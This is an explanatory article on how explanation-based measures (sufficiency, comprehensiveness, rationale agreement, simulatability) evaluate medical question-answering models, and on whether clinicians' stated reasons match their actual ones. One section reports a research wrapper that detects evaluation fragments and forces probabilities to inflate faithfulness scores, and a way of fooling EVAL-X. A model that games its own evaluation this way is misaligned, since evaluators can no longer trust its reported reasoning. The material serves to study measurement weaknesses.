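# Do explanation-based measures show how medical question-answering models reason? Sufficiency, expert rationales and clinicians' actual reasons

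## What the explanations of medical models are used to measure

A medical question-answering model is a computer program, today usually a large language model, that takes a description of a patient or a medical problem and returns an answer, such as a diagnosis, a treatment, or a decision about how soon someone needs to see a doctor. Most such models can also return an explanation, and researchers who evaluate them often score both. Scoring the answer is easy when there is an answer key. It is harder to determine how the model reached the answer and whether it did so in anything like the way a competent clinician would, and researchers score the explanation to find out.

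Nobody can directly observe how a medical model reasons, so evaluators rely on proxy measures that are easier to score. Two are common. *Sufficiency* is whether the explanation alone is enough to preserve the model's answer. A rationale is the set of reasons a person or model gives for an answer, and *rationale agreement* is whether the model's explanation matches the reasons that clinicians wrote or marked for the same case. What a good score on either measure shows about clinical reasoning depends a good deal on whose reasons, and which kind of reasons, the evaluator has in mind.

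### An exam question and a triage note

Much of the research uses exam questions. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, reviewed the hundred most cited papers on medical language models and found that MedQA was the most frequently used benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers). Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled MedQA from medical board exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. Some ask for a single fact, while others open with a vignette (a short written patient case) and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next examination.

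In one vignette, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex once on a recent trip to Cancun. He has no rash or lesions. His urine contains white blood cells, and the urine culture grows nothing. The options are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer marked correct is chlamydia.

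Triage is a different sort of task. It means sorting patients as they arrive at an emergency department, so that those in most danger get care first. Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale that runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions for the nurse to take in order:

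- Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
- Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- How many different kinds of resource, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
- Are the vital signs outside the limits? For an adult the limits are a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or oxygen saturation below 92%. If any of them applies, the nurse reconsiders and may raise the level.

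One of the handbook's practice cases is a 28-year-old woman with generalized abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. Her heart rate is 120, her breathing rate 22 and her blood pressure 92/50. The nurse should raise her from level 3 to level 2. The official reason is that her rapid pulse and breathing and low blood pressure make her high-risk, and that she could be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (one implanted outside the womb).

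Researchers have also given this task to language models. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* compares the levels that OpenAI's GPT-4 assigns with those of medical experts. Outside a handbook, though, a triage note has no answer key. The level is a judgement, usually checked against another clinician's.

### Why evaluators look past the answer

A model might learn the crude rule of choosing chlamydia whenever a vignette mentions unprotected sex and pain on urination. It would answer the Cancun question correctly. If the culture instead grew *E. coli*, the usual cause of an ordinary bladder infection, and *E. coli* were added to the options, the model would still choose chlamydia, which would now be wrong. Accuracy on the original question cannot distinguish this model from one whose answer depends on the white cells and the negative culture. A large enough set of questions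 would expose the rule, but only if it included cases where the rule gives the wrong answer.

Exam writers had no particular reason to include them, because the exams were for people. Alaa and colleagues point out that licensing exams are themselves proxies. Examiners refined them over decades by watching how human candidates perform, and there is no compelling reason to assume that a score means the same thing for a language model.

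Such complaints are now common. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks mostly evaluate outcomes rather than the underlying process. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, point out that a correct final answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

*Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, distinguishes evaluation of the conclusion, evaluation of the rationale, "mechanistic" evaluation of signals inside the model, and interactive evaluation, in which the tester challenges the model in a dialogue or game. Rationale agreement is clearly an evaluation of the rationale. Sufficiency is harder to classify because it starts from a rationale but tests it by running the model again.

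### The forms an explanation takes

The simplest explanation is a selection from the input, called a marked rationale. In the triage note, it might be only the pulse and the blood pressure. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, calls such selections highlights. Some researchers prefer this name because "rationale" implies a human-like intent that a model may not have.

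An attribution method produces something finer-grained. It gives every token of the input (a word or a piece of one) a number, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the result as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), in which aᵢ estimates how much the i-th token mattered to the model's prediction. Methods differ in how they arrive at the numbers:

- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a token and record how far the output moves.
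- Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's numerical representation.
- Local surrogate methods fit a simple, readable model to the behaviour of the complicated one around a single case.
- Shapley methods, which come from game theory, work out what a token adds across many combinations of the other tokens.

Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens turns the list into a marked rationale, which an evaluator can then compare with the passages a clinician marked.

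A written rationale is new text, so it can include information that the input lacks. The facts of the triage case never mention "ectopic pregnancy". The term comes from medical knowledge, and the explanation would be hard to follow without it.

Whether a written rationale can influence a model's answer depends on the order in which the two are generated. In what Sun calls a predict-then-explain design, the model first draws its answer y from p(y | x), the probabilities of the possible answers given the case x, and then draws the rationale z from p(z | x, y). The rationale cannot influence the answer because the answer is generated first. It may still correctly describe what did influence the answer, but the procedure does not ensure this. In an explain-then-predict design, the model draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z), so the rationale can influence the answer. It may not do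 so, because the model still has access to the case and may produce the same answer whatever the rationale contains. Other systems generate the answer and rationale together.

Chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer, usually has the explain-then-predict structure. Researchers introduced it mainly to make models more accurate on problems with several steps. It also came to be used as an explanation, but the gain in accuracy does not show whether the steps describe how the model reached its answer.

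### Where reference rationales come from

To measure agreement, an evaluator needs a reference rationale to compare with the model's explanation. In the general datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed, these rationales came mostly from crowd workers, and some came from students, experts or the researchers themselves. In a few datasets, the explanations were extracted automatically from existing text.

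Medical benchmarks draw on clinicians and medical publications, but only some of this material is meant as a record of thinking. Jiang and colleagues describe three such benchmarks. MedThink-Bench has 500 questions for which experts wrote step-by-step rationales. MedR-Bench has 1,453 patient cases and takes its reference reasoning from case reports, which doctors normally write for their colleagues after settling on a diagnosis. HealthBench uses scoring criteria written by physicians, which describe what a good reply should contain rather than how anybody reasoned.

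The human explanations that Wiegreffe and Marasović catalogue justify the *true* label, which is a further limitation of any such dataset. For the woman with abdominal pain, the reference explains why level 2 is correct, but not why a given model chose level 2. If the model chose level 3, the reference explains a decision that the model never made.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Most later work relies on this distinction. Researchers already used both ideas but often conflated them, and Jacovi and Goldberg argued that anyone evaluating explanations should state which one they are measuring and test it separately.

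*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to show that a convincing explanation may not be faithful. A system starts with an explanation that is both convincing and accurate. The system is then replaced with one that reaches its decisions differently, while the explanation stays the same. The explanation is as convincing as before, but it no longer describes how the system reaches its decisions.

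Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules apply directly to medical evaluation. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness by an explanation's quality, because if they could tell how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. The second is that a test of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, because these bring in expectations about what the model ought to do. Explanations of wrong predictions must also be testable. By these rules, rationale agreement cannot test faithfulness, however expert the clinicians who supplied the reference rationales. It measures how closely an explanation matches what people find relevant, and Sun accordingly treats agreement with human highlights as a proxy for plausibility.

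Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are usually used together, are both meant to measure faithfulness. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's prediction weakens when the evaluator removes the rationale from the input. Sun notes that a model's decision process is not observable, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend that researchers ask *how* faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails.

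### Three things a good score might reflect

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Alaa and colleagues trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, who were concerned with traits that no instrument measures directly. To validate a depression questionnaire, for example, researchers check whether its scores agree with psychiatrists' diagnoses and with other measures of depression, and whether its items cover the recognised symptoms. An explanation score needs the same kind of evidence before anyone can treat it as a measure of clinical reasoning.

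A measure of reasoning also needs a clear definition of reasoning. According to Jiang and colleagues, medical educators have not agreed on one for clinical reasoning. Their working definition is integrating and updating information, across time and sources, to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem and a defensible plan. They also limit themselves to *expressed* reasoning, meaning what a response shows, and treat how the model produced it as a separate question. That restriction is reasonable, but a reader who sees a high "reasoning" score may well not notice it.

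Explanation-based measures can have at least three targets. The first is the model's reasons, meaning whatever in the input and the model's internal processing produced the output (the word "reasons" need not imply anything like human thought). The second is the clinician's stated reasons, meaning what the clinician wrote, said or marked. The third is the clinician's actual reasons, meaning the cues that influenced the decision, such as a symptom, a vital sign or the patient's age. Jiang and colleagues observe that the tools teachers use to assess trainees generally rely on the assumption that what someone writes can be taken as an account of their reasoning. Research on clinicians' judgement has tested this assumption.

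The triage case shows how the three can differ. Suppose a nurse assigns the woman level 2 and writes "fast pulse, fast breathing, low blood pressure, possible ruptured ectopic". A model given the same facts outputs level 2 and generates nearly the same sentence, so its rationale agreement is close to perfect.

Now suppose an experimenter replaces all the vital signs with normal ones, and the model still outputs level 2. The experimenter then restores them and deletes the date of the last period, and the output drops to level 3. This imagined model's decision depended on the missed period, which is not the reason given in its sentence. The missed period is a defensible reason, since the Emergency Nurses Association lists a possible ectopic pregnancy, even in a stable patient, among the high-risk situations that merit level 2. But a model that relies on it could assign level 3 to a 60-year-old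 man with the same pain and vital signs who is bleeding from some other cause, and leave him waiting.

Suppose too that the nurse had decided before taking the pulse, because the woman came in pale and sweating. The nurse then measured and recorded the vital signs because the algorithm requires them and a colleague can check them. The nurse did not record the woman's pallor in the note, so the model could not have used it. The model's explanation therefore matches the nurse's stated reasons but misses the actual reasons for both the model's output and the nurse's decision.

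Which of these mismatches matters depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to predict which patients a model will get wrong needs to know the model's reasons. Someone building a system to reproduce an experienced nurse's skill needs to know the nurse's actual reasons. A teacher checking that a justification follows the protocol may need only the stated reasons.

Only the stated reasons are written down. To find either of the other two, an investigator has to change the cues in a case and see whether the decision changes, by rerunning the model or giving clinicians altered vignettes. Changing one cue at a time may not be enough. The woman's pulse and breathing rate are both over the limit, so if only one were restored to normal, the other would still prompt the nurse to reconsider.

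## How sufficiency is calculated and where it can mislead

The usual formula for sufficiency comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Most of the texts are everyday writing, such as film reviews and Wikipedia articles, but one dataset consists of clinical trial reports. DeYoung and colleagues proposed sufficiency and comprehensiveness as first attempts at measuring faithfulness, and wrote that the best way to measure it was still an open question.

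### The two formulas

The evaluator runs the model three times: on the full text, on the rationale alone, and on the rest of the text with the rationale deleted. Each time the evaluator records p, the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose for the full text, whether or not that answer is right. Then:

- sufficiency = p(full) − p(rationale only)
- comprehensiveness = p(full) − p(rest only)

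The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a *low* score is good. The score measures how much confidence the model loses when only the rationale remains. For comprehensiveness, a high score is good, because deleting an important passage should weaken the prediction.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, turned the first score round and kept both between 0 and 1:

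- sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale only))
- comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(rest only))

Suppose a triage model gives "emergency" a probability of 0.92 on a full note, 0.90 on the passage that a clinician marked, and 0.88 on the rest of the note. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04 under either definition, but the sufficiency score depends on which formula the evaluator uses. The table includes a third version from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023).

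| Version | Sufficiency formula | Score here | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | p(full) − p(rationale only) | 0.02 | Low |
| Carton and colleagues | 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale only)) | 0.98 | High |
| Hsia and colleagues | p(rationale only) − p(full) | −0.02 | High |

All three describe the same loss of two percentage points. Papers still use different conventions. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) lists low sufficiency as better, while *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) treats high sufficiency as better. Readers have to check the direction before interpreting a results table. From here on, "high sufficiency" means a good score, and the worked figures use Carton and colleagues' bounded version.

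To score attribution methods, DeYoung and colleagues keep or delete the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also score words picked at random, since without this baseline it would be hard to tell whether a loss of confidence was large. On film reviews, keeping only random words lowered the model's confidence by 0.330 on average, against 0.093 for words chosen by LIME, a local surrogate method. On a dataset of sentence pairs, keeping only the words with the highest attention weights (internal weights that set how much the model draws on each word) lowered confidence by 0.583, more than the 0.487 for random words.

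### Redundant evidence

In the triage example, sufficiency is 0.98 and comprehensiveness is 0.04. The marked passage is almost enough to preserve the answer on its own, but removing it has little effect. Suppose the passage is "heart rate 120, blood pressure 92/50" and appears in two different notes.

In one note, the text outside the rationale describes abdominal pain, a last period eight weeks ago and a patient who is pale and sweating. These are also signs of danger, and a competent nurse might well choose "emergency" from them alone. The low comprehensiveness reflects redundant evidence, which is common in sick patients, rather than a fault in the model.

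In the other note, the only alarming detail in the rest of the text is "arrived by ambulance". The model has learned a shortcut, because patients who come by ambulance are often seriously ill. It may also output "emergency" for someone with a sprained ankle who had no other way to get to hospital.

If the model gives 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88 in both cases, the scores are identical, because the formulas use only those three probabilities and not the content of the rest of the note. Deleting the ambulance phrase alone would not distinguish the cases, since the vital signs would still support the answer. Deleting the phrase and the vital signs would lower the probability, but so would deleting the vital signs and the symptoms from the first note. A better test is to add "arrived by ambulance" to the note of a patient whose findings are all normal and see whether the output changes.

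Carton and colleagues found a real case of redundancy in a Wikipedia comment that contained two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator had marked. The marked words had a sufficiency of 1.0, but their comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the unmarked attack was enough to maintain the model's prediction.

Redundancy can also make the two scores favour different explanations. A model might output "emergency" when a note has both a fast pulse and low blood pressure, or both abdominal pain and a missed period. For a note with all four findings, one explanation marks the pulse and blood pressure. These make a complete pair, so keeping only them preserves the answer, and deleting them changes little because the other pair remains. Another explanation marks the blood pressure and the missed period. Neither pair is complete whether these two findings are kept alone or deleted. If p falls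 from 0.92 to 0.35 when only they are kept and to 0.40 when they are deleted, this explanation has a sufficiency of 0.43 and a comprehensiveness of 0.52. The first explanation therefore scores higher on sufficiency but lower on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible. They argue that requiring an explanation to reflect the model's behaviour doesn't settle which comparisons should count, so an evaluator has to justify that choice by how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to applicants they reject. By the same reasoning, a hospital checking whether a model uses shortcuts should care about comprehensiveness, because a low score suggests that something outside the marked passage can produce the answer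 by itself.

Another possible reason for the triage scores is that the model outputs "emergency" for almost any input. Carton and colleagues found this problem in the Wikipedia data, where the model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. The annotator had marked nothing in one harmless comment, and this empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971.

Their remedy is to scale each score by the null difference, which is the drop in the model's probability for its answer when the full text is replaced with a blank one. Normalised comprehensiveness is comprehensiveness divided by the null difference, and normalised sufficiency is the share of the null difference that the rationale recovers. If the triage model gives "emergency" 0.30 on a blank note, the null difference is 0.62. Normalised sufficiency is then 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.04/0.62, or about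 0.06. If the model gives "emergency" 0.88 on a blank note, the null difference is only 0.04, so normalised sufficiency falls to 0.50 and normalised comprehensiveness rises to 1.00.

Normalisation therefore shows when a model has a strong default answer. It does not distinguish the genuine symptoms from the ambulance, since the blank note could get 0.30 in both cases. The scores also become unstable when the null difference is tiny. If it is 0.04, changing one probability by 0.01 can move a score by a quarter of its range.

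### Inputs unlike anything in training

Developers normally train a triage model on whole notes, but a sufficiency test gives it only a fragment, such as "heart rate 120, blood pressure 92/50". Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution because they do not resemble the model's training data. If the probability of the model's original prediction falls, the missing symptoms may have mattered, or the model may respond erratically to fragments.

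Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection more precisely in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a given trained model, removing the words certainly caused the change in output, but it is unclear what that change reflects. They imagine a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. An evaluator "deletes" a word by replacing it with a blank marker that never appeared in training. Because the model has learned nothing about the marker, its output for it depends largely on the random numbers used to start training and on the settings its designers chose. The evaluator then calculates every score by subtracting this more or less arbitrary output from a meaningful one, although people expect the score to show what the model learned from data.

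How the evaluator removes words also affects the result. Hase, Xie and Bansal compared five methods, including deleting words, replacing them with a marker and setting their numerical representations to zero. With the same words removed from the same texts, one model's accuracy varied by as much as 10 percentage points depending on the method.

Their fix, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of each training example with most of the words removed at random, so that fragments become familiar inputs. It lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on cut-down texts by up to 22.9 points. Explanation scores often got worse. For explanations found by random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had been inflating the earlier scores.

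Hase, Xie and Bansal do not claim that the repair removes all influence of the random starting numbers. It also requires retraining, which a hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot do, and the scores would then describe the retrained model rather than the original. Carton and colleagues tried a related approach, training models on rationales alone. Accuracy on rationales rose in four of six datasets, so a passage that looks insufficient for a model trained on full texts may contain enough information for a model that has learned to use it.

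### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed how far behaviour on fragments can diverge from behaviour on whole texts. They built a wrapper around an ordinary model. Its main part is a detector that they trained to recognise whether an input is a normal text, a rationale on its own or a text with the rationale removed. What happens next depends on the detector's verdict:

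1. For a normal text, the wrapper passes the input to the original model and returns its output unchanged.
2. For a rationale on its own, it sets the probability of the original answer to 1.
3. For a text with the rationale removed, it sets that probability to 0.

On film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention weights, without changing the explanations or the accuracy on normal reviews. On a dataset of yes/no questions, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, far above the score of any real explanation method without the wrapper. Sufficiency rose less, by 0.05 on average for the reviews and 0.20 for the questions. It had less room to rise because the original model was already fairly confident on the rationales.

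With a perfect wrapper, the triage model would score 1.00 on sufficiency and 0.92 on comprehensiveness. Given the whole note, it would still output "emergency" for a patient with a sprained ankle who arrived by ambulance.

The experiment shows that a model can get good scores however it behaves on real notes. It does not show that ordinary models get good scores this way, and few developers would build such a device on purpose. But the possibility matters once developers start to optimise the scores, as they have reason to do when a benchmark uses them. Schuff and colleagues found a related problem on a question-answering leaderboard that ranks systems partly by how well their explanations match marked facts. The scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations, and became less informative the more developers used them.

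Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a proposed fix that tests rationales on a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. They took the original model's answer and selected words statistically typical of that answer, without regard to how the original model worked. With ten such words, the separate model reached 83.7% accuracy, close enough to the original model's 92.5% to escape detection.

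### Two other meanings of "sufficient"

In logic, facts are sufficient for an answer if the answer must be right whenever the facts are true. Under the Emergency Severity Index, the need for an immediate lifesaving intervention guarantees level 1, but a fast pulse does not determine the level. Findings seldom guarantee a diagnosis. Those in the Cancun vignette make chlamydia the best of the four options, but they do not rule out every infection missing from the list. A model can be very confident in an answer that the facts do not guarantee, so a high score from the ERASER formula is not evidence that the answer follows logically from the facts.

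The nearest computational counterpart is Anchors, a method that Hase, Xie and Bansal included in their comparison. It searches for a set of words that almost always yields the same prediction when the rest of the text varies. Varying the rest is a harder test than deleting it, because the new text may contain evidence for another answer. The words Anchors finds almost guarantee the model's prediction, but that prediction may be medically wrong.

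"Sufficient" can also mean that a reader can recover the model's answer from the explanation. Researchers call this simulatability, and the reader, or simulator, may be a person or a second model. It is the usual test for written rationales, because their wording is new and an evaluator cannot cut it out of the patient's note. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the ERASER measures as unsuitable for natural-language explanations.

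An explanation can easily pass the recovery test by restating the model's answer without explaining it, as in "This is an emergency because the patient needs emergency care." Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage. Good explanations often leak the answer too. By their estimate, human explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in a dataset of common-sense questions and 97% in a dataset of sentence pairs. Leakage would be hard to avoid in medicine because an explanation of why the Cancun patient has chlamydia will normally mention chlamydia.

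Their remedy keeps the leaking explanations but scores them separately. For each case, the simulator predicts the model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, the case goes into the leaking group. The gain for a case is 1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The final score, LAS, is the plain average of the two groups' mean gains:

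LAS = ½ (mean gain when leaking + mean gain when not leaking)

Suppose 90 of 100 triage explanations leak. For those 90, the simulator is right 70 times from the note alone and 90 times with the explanation, a gain of 0.22. For the ten that don't leak, it is right six times without the explanation and seven times with it, a gain of 0.10. LAS, the average of these two gains, is 0.16, while the unadjusted gain across all 100 is 0.21.

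The example also shows two weaknesses of LAS. The ten explanations that do not leak have the same total weight as the ninety that do, so one changed prediction among the ten moves LAS by 0.05. LAS also still rewards improvement within the leaking group, where the simulator may have improved only because the explanation gave it the answer. When every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined because the non-leaking group is empty.

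In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They took true/false questions that came with supporting facts and wrote other explanations that added the answer to the facts, restated the question and answer as a sentence, or gave only the answer. They then compared LAS with another score, rationale quality. *REV* (2022) describes rationale quality as making no adjustment for leakage and using the correct answer instead of the model's. Their own score, RORA, uses an evaluator trained to ignore words that give the answer away.

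| Score | Facts | Facts plus answer | Restated question and answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranks the genuine facts above the empty restatements. It finds the words that leak the answer by using a small model too simple to learn much beyond shortcuts. It then rewrites those words to suggest different answers and trains the evaluator on all the versions, so that the evaluator stops using those words. Jiang, Lu and colleagues note that RORA measures only how informative a rationale is, not whether it is true or consistent.

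Medical explanations would probably be hard for RORA to evaluate. "Possible ruptured ectopic pregnancy" strongly suggests a high triage level, so a small model could learn to treat "ectopic" as a leak, even though it is the most informative word in the explanation.

People may not judge the problem reliably either. When Hase, Zhang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings.

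### Remaining uses and newer repairs

The ERASER scores are most useful for comparing several explanation methods on one model, using the same texts, the same way of deleting words and a random baseline. They need no human rationales and can test explanations of wrong answers, as Jacovi and Goldberg's rules require. A large drop after deletion also shows that the output depended on the passage being there, even if some of the drop occurred because the shortened text was unusual.

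Sufficiency is much less reliable for comparing models. Carton and colleagues found that, in five of six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than for much simpler methods such as logistic regression or random forests. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled.

A developer can avoid the deletion test by building a system in two parts, one that selects a passage and another that answers from that passage alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such rationales as faithful by construction. However, Hsia and colleagues point out that if the two parts are trained together, the selector may learn to pick a full stop for every positive answer and a comma for every negative one. The second part would then answer only from the punctuation, and the rationale would not show the real reasons, which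 would lie in the selector.

Several repairs change how the evaluator removes information. *Noiser* (2025) uses "soft" versions of both scores, which Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023. Instead of keeping or deleting whole words, the evaluator randomly blanks out parts of each word's numerical representation, in proportion to the word's importance score. This accounts for differences between important words, but the model still receives inputs that it would not receive in normal use. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) lists unfamiliar inputs as a risk of calculating sufficiency.

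*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adapts sufficiency and related measures to chain of thought, partly by blocking the model's access to chosen parts of the text while it produces the answer. In a validation test on two models, a new measure meant to show whether the written steps were necessary ranked the models in the opposite order from that predicted.

A different approach keeps the inputs realistic and asks the simulator about a *new* case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation, as opposed to forward simulation, in which the simulator predicts the answer that the explanation was about. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed a second model a patient profile, the first model's answer and a profile that differed in one or two features. The second model then predicted the first model's answer to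 the new profile, once with the explanation and once without. It already knew the original answer, so an explanation that only named the diagnosis would add nothing. Their score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 76%, NSG is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer, Mayne and colleagues found NSG values from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger, so the benefit did not come only from general knowledge of the subject. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the new case wrong after reading them.

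Other experiments are less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that the explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five simulators, and suggests that its result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which used questions with hints planted in them, NSG was negative for both models tested, at −0.083 and −0.190. The paper proposes a repair that changes the input instead of the score. If a hint influences the answer but the explanation does not mention it, the system removes the hint and asks again. In triage, this would mean removing "arrived by ambulance" before the model sees the note, which requires someone to have already noticed the shortcut.

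*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both people and models predict answers, but that the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new cases. For the triage model, a useful test case is a patient with normal findings who came by ambulance. If the explanation cites only the vital signs, a reader would predict low urgency, and an output of "emergency" would show that the explanation left something out. If the test set contains no such patient, the shortcut can go unnoticed under this measure too.

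## Do clinicians' stated reasons match the reasons they use?

A clinician's explanation, like a model's, can leave out something that affected the decision or include a finding that made no difference. This limits what rationale agreement can show about clinical reasoning. Psychologists were studying this problem long before language models existed.

### How judgement analysis works

Judgement analysis, also called policy capturing, estimates how much each cue affects one person's decisions. It comes from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pointed out that people usually cannot observe the thing they are judging, such as how active a disease is, and have to infer it from cues that are only loosely related to it. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, reviewed its use in medicine. A study of self-insight usually has four steps:

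1. The researchers write vignettes in which the chosen cues vary from case to case.
2. A clinician judges every vignette, often on a numerical scale.
3. The researchers fit a regression, which is an equation that predicts the clinician's ratings from the cues. Its coefficients are the cue weights.
4. The clinician states how much each cue mattered, and the researchers compare the two sets of weights.

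Suppose the nurse who decided from a woman's pallor but wrote down her vital signs now rates the urgency of eight vignettes from 0 to 100. The vignettes cover every combination of three cues.

| Pale and sweating | Fast pulse | Low blood pressure | Nurse's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 23 |
| No | Yes | No | 21 |
| No | No | Yes | 29 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 27 |
| Yes | No | No | 57 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 67 |
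| Yes | No | Yes | 63 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 73 |

The four pale patients have an average rating of 65 and the other four an average of 25, so pallor adds 40 points. The same subtraction gives 4 points for a fast pulse and 6 for low blood pressure. Because each combination appears exactly once, a regression gives the same numbers:

rating = 20 + 40 × pallor + 4 × fast pulse + 6 × low blood pressure

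Each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The equation fits the nurse's ratings well but not perfectly. For the patient with only a fast pulse, it predicts 24, and the nurse gave a rating of 21. Pallor has 80% of the total weight, pulse 8% and blood pressure 12%.

Suppose the nurse then divides 100 points among the cues by how much each one mattered, giving 20 to pallor and 40 to each vital sign. By these stated weights, a patient with a fast pulse and low blood pressure but normal colour scores 80, while a pale patient with normal vital signs scores 20. The nurse actually rated them 27 and 57, so the stated weights rank the two patients in the opposite order to the nurse's ratings.

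Real studies need more cases, because people are less consistent than this and there are more cues. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018) gave 28 Irish general practitioners (GPs) 34 versions of the same fictional man with chronic back pain, varying his mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. For the typical GP, the equation accounted for 80% of the variance in ratings of how severe the case was. Pain had 98% of the weight in one GP's equation and mobility had 90% in another's, and the two equations fitted about equally well. The weights also changed with the judgement being made. Motivation was the most heavily weighted cue for 39% of the GPs when they judged the risk of future disability, but for none of them when they judged current severity. A reference rationale from one clinician, answering one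 question, may therefore be a poor guide to how another clinician would use the same case.

### What doctors say they use

Dwyer and colleagues did not ask the GPs to state their weights, but Evans, Harries and colleagues had done so in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1993), a study of 35 GPs around Plymouth in England. Each GP saw 130 imaginary patients on a computer and indicated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Thirteen cues varied between patients. Immediately afterwards, the GPs went through the list of cues with a researcher, said which way each one had influenced them, and rated its importance from 0 to 10.

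The table shows how many GPs said a cue made them more likely to prescribe, and how many had ratings in which the effect was statistically significant. Thirty-four GPs gave usable interviews and 33 gave usable ratings.

| Cue | Said it counted in favour (of 34) | Ratings showed it (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
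| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Patient keen on treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Male sex | 25 | 5 |

The GPs were right about cholesterol, and most were right about diabetes. But they gave family history and diabetes the same typical importance score, 7 out of 10, although diabetes affected their ratings much more. Evans and colleagues suggest that the GPs knew these risk factors were relevant but could not weigh so many at once.

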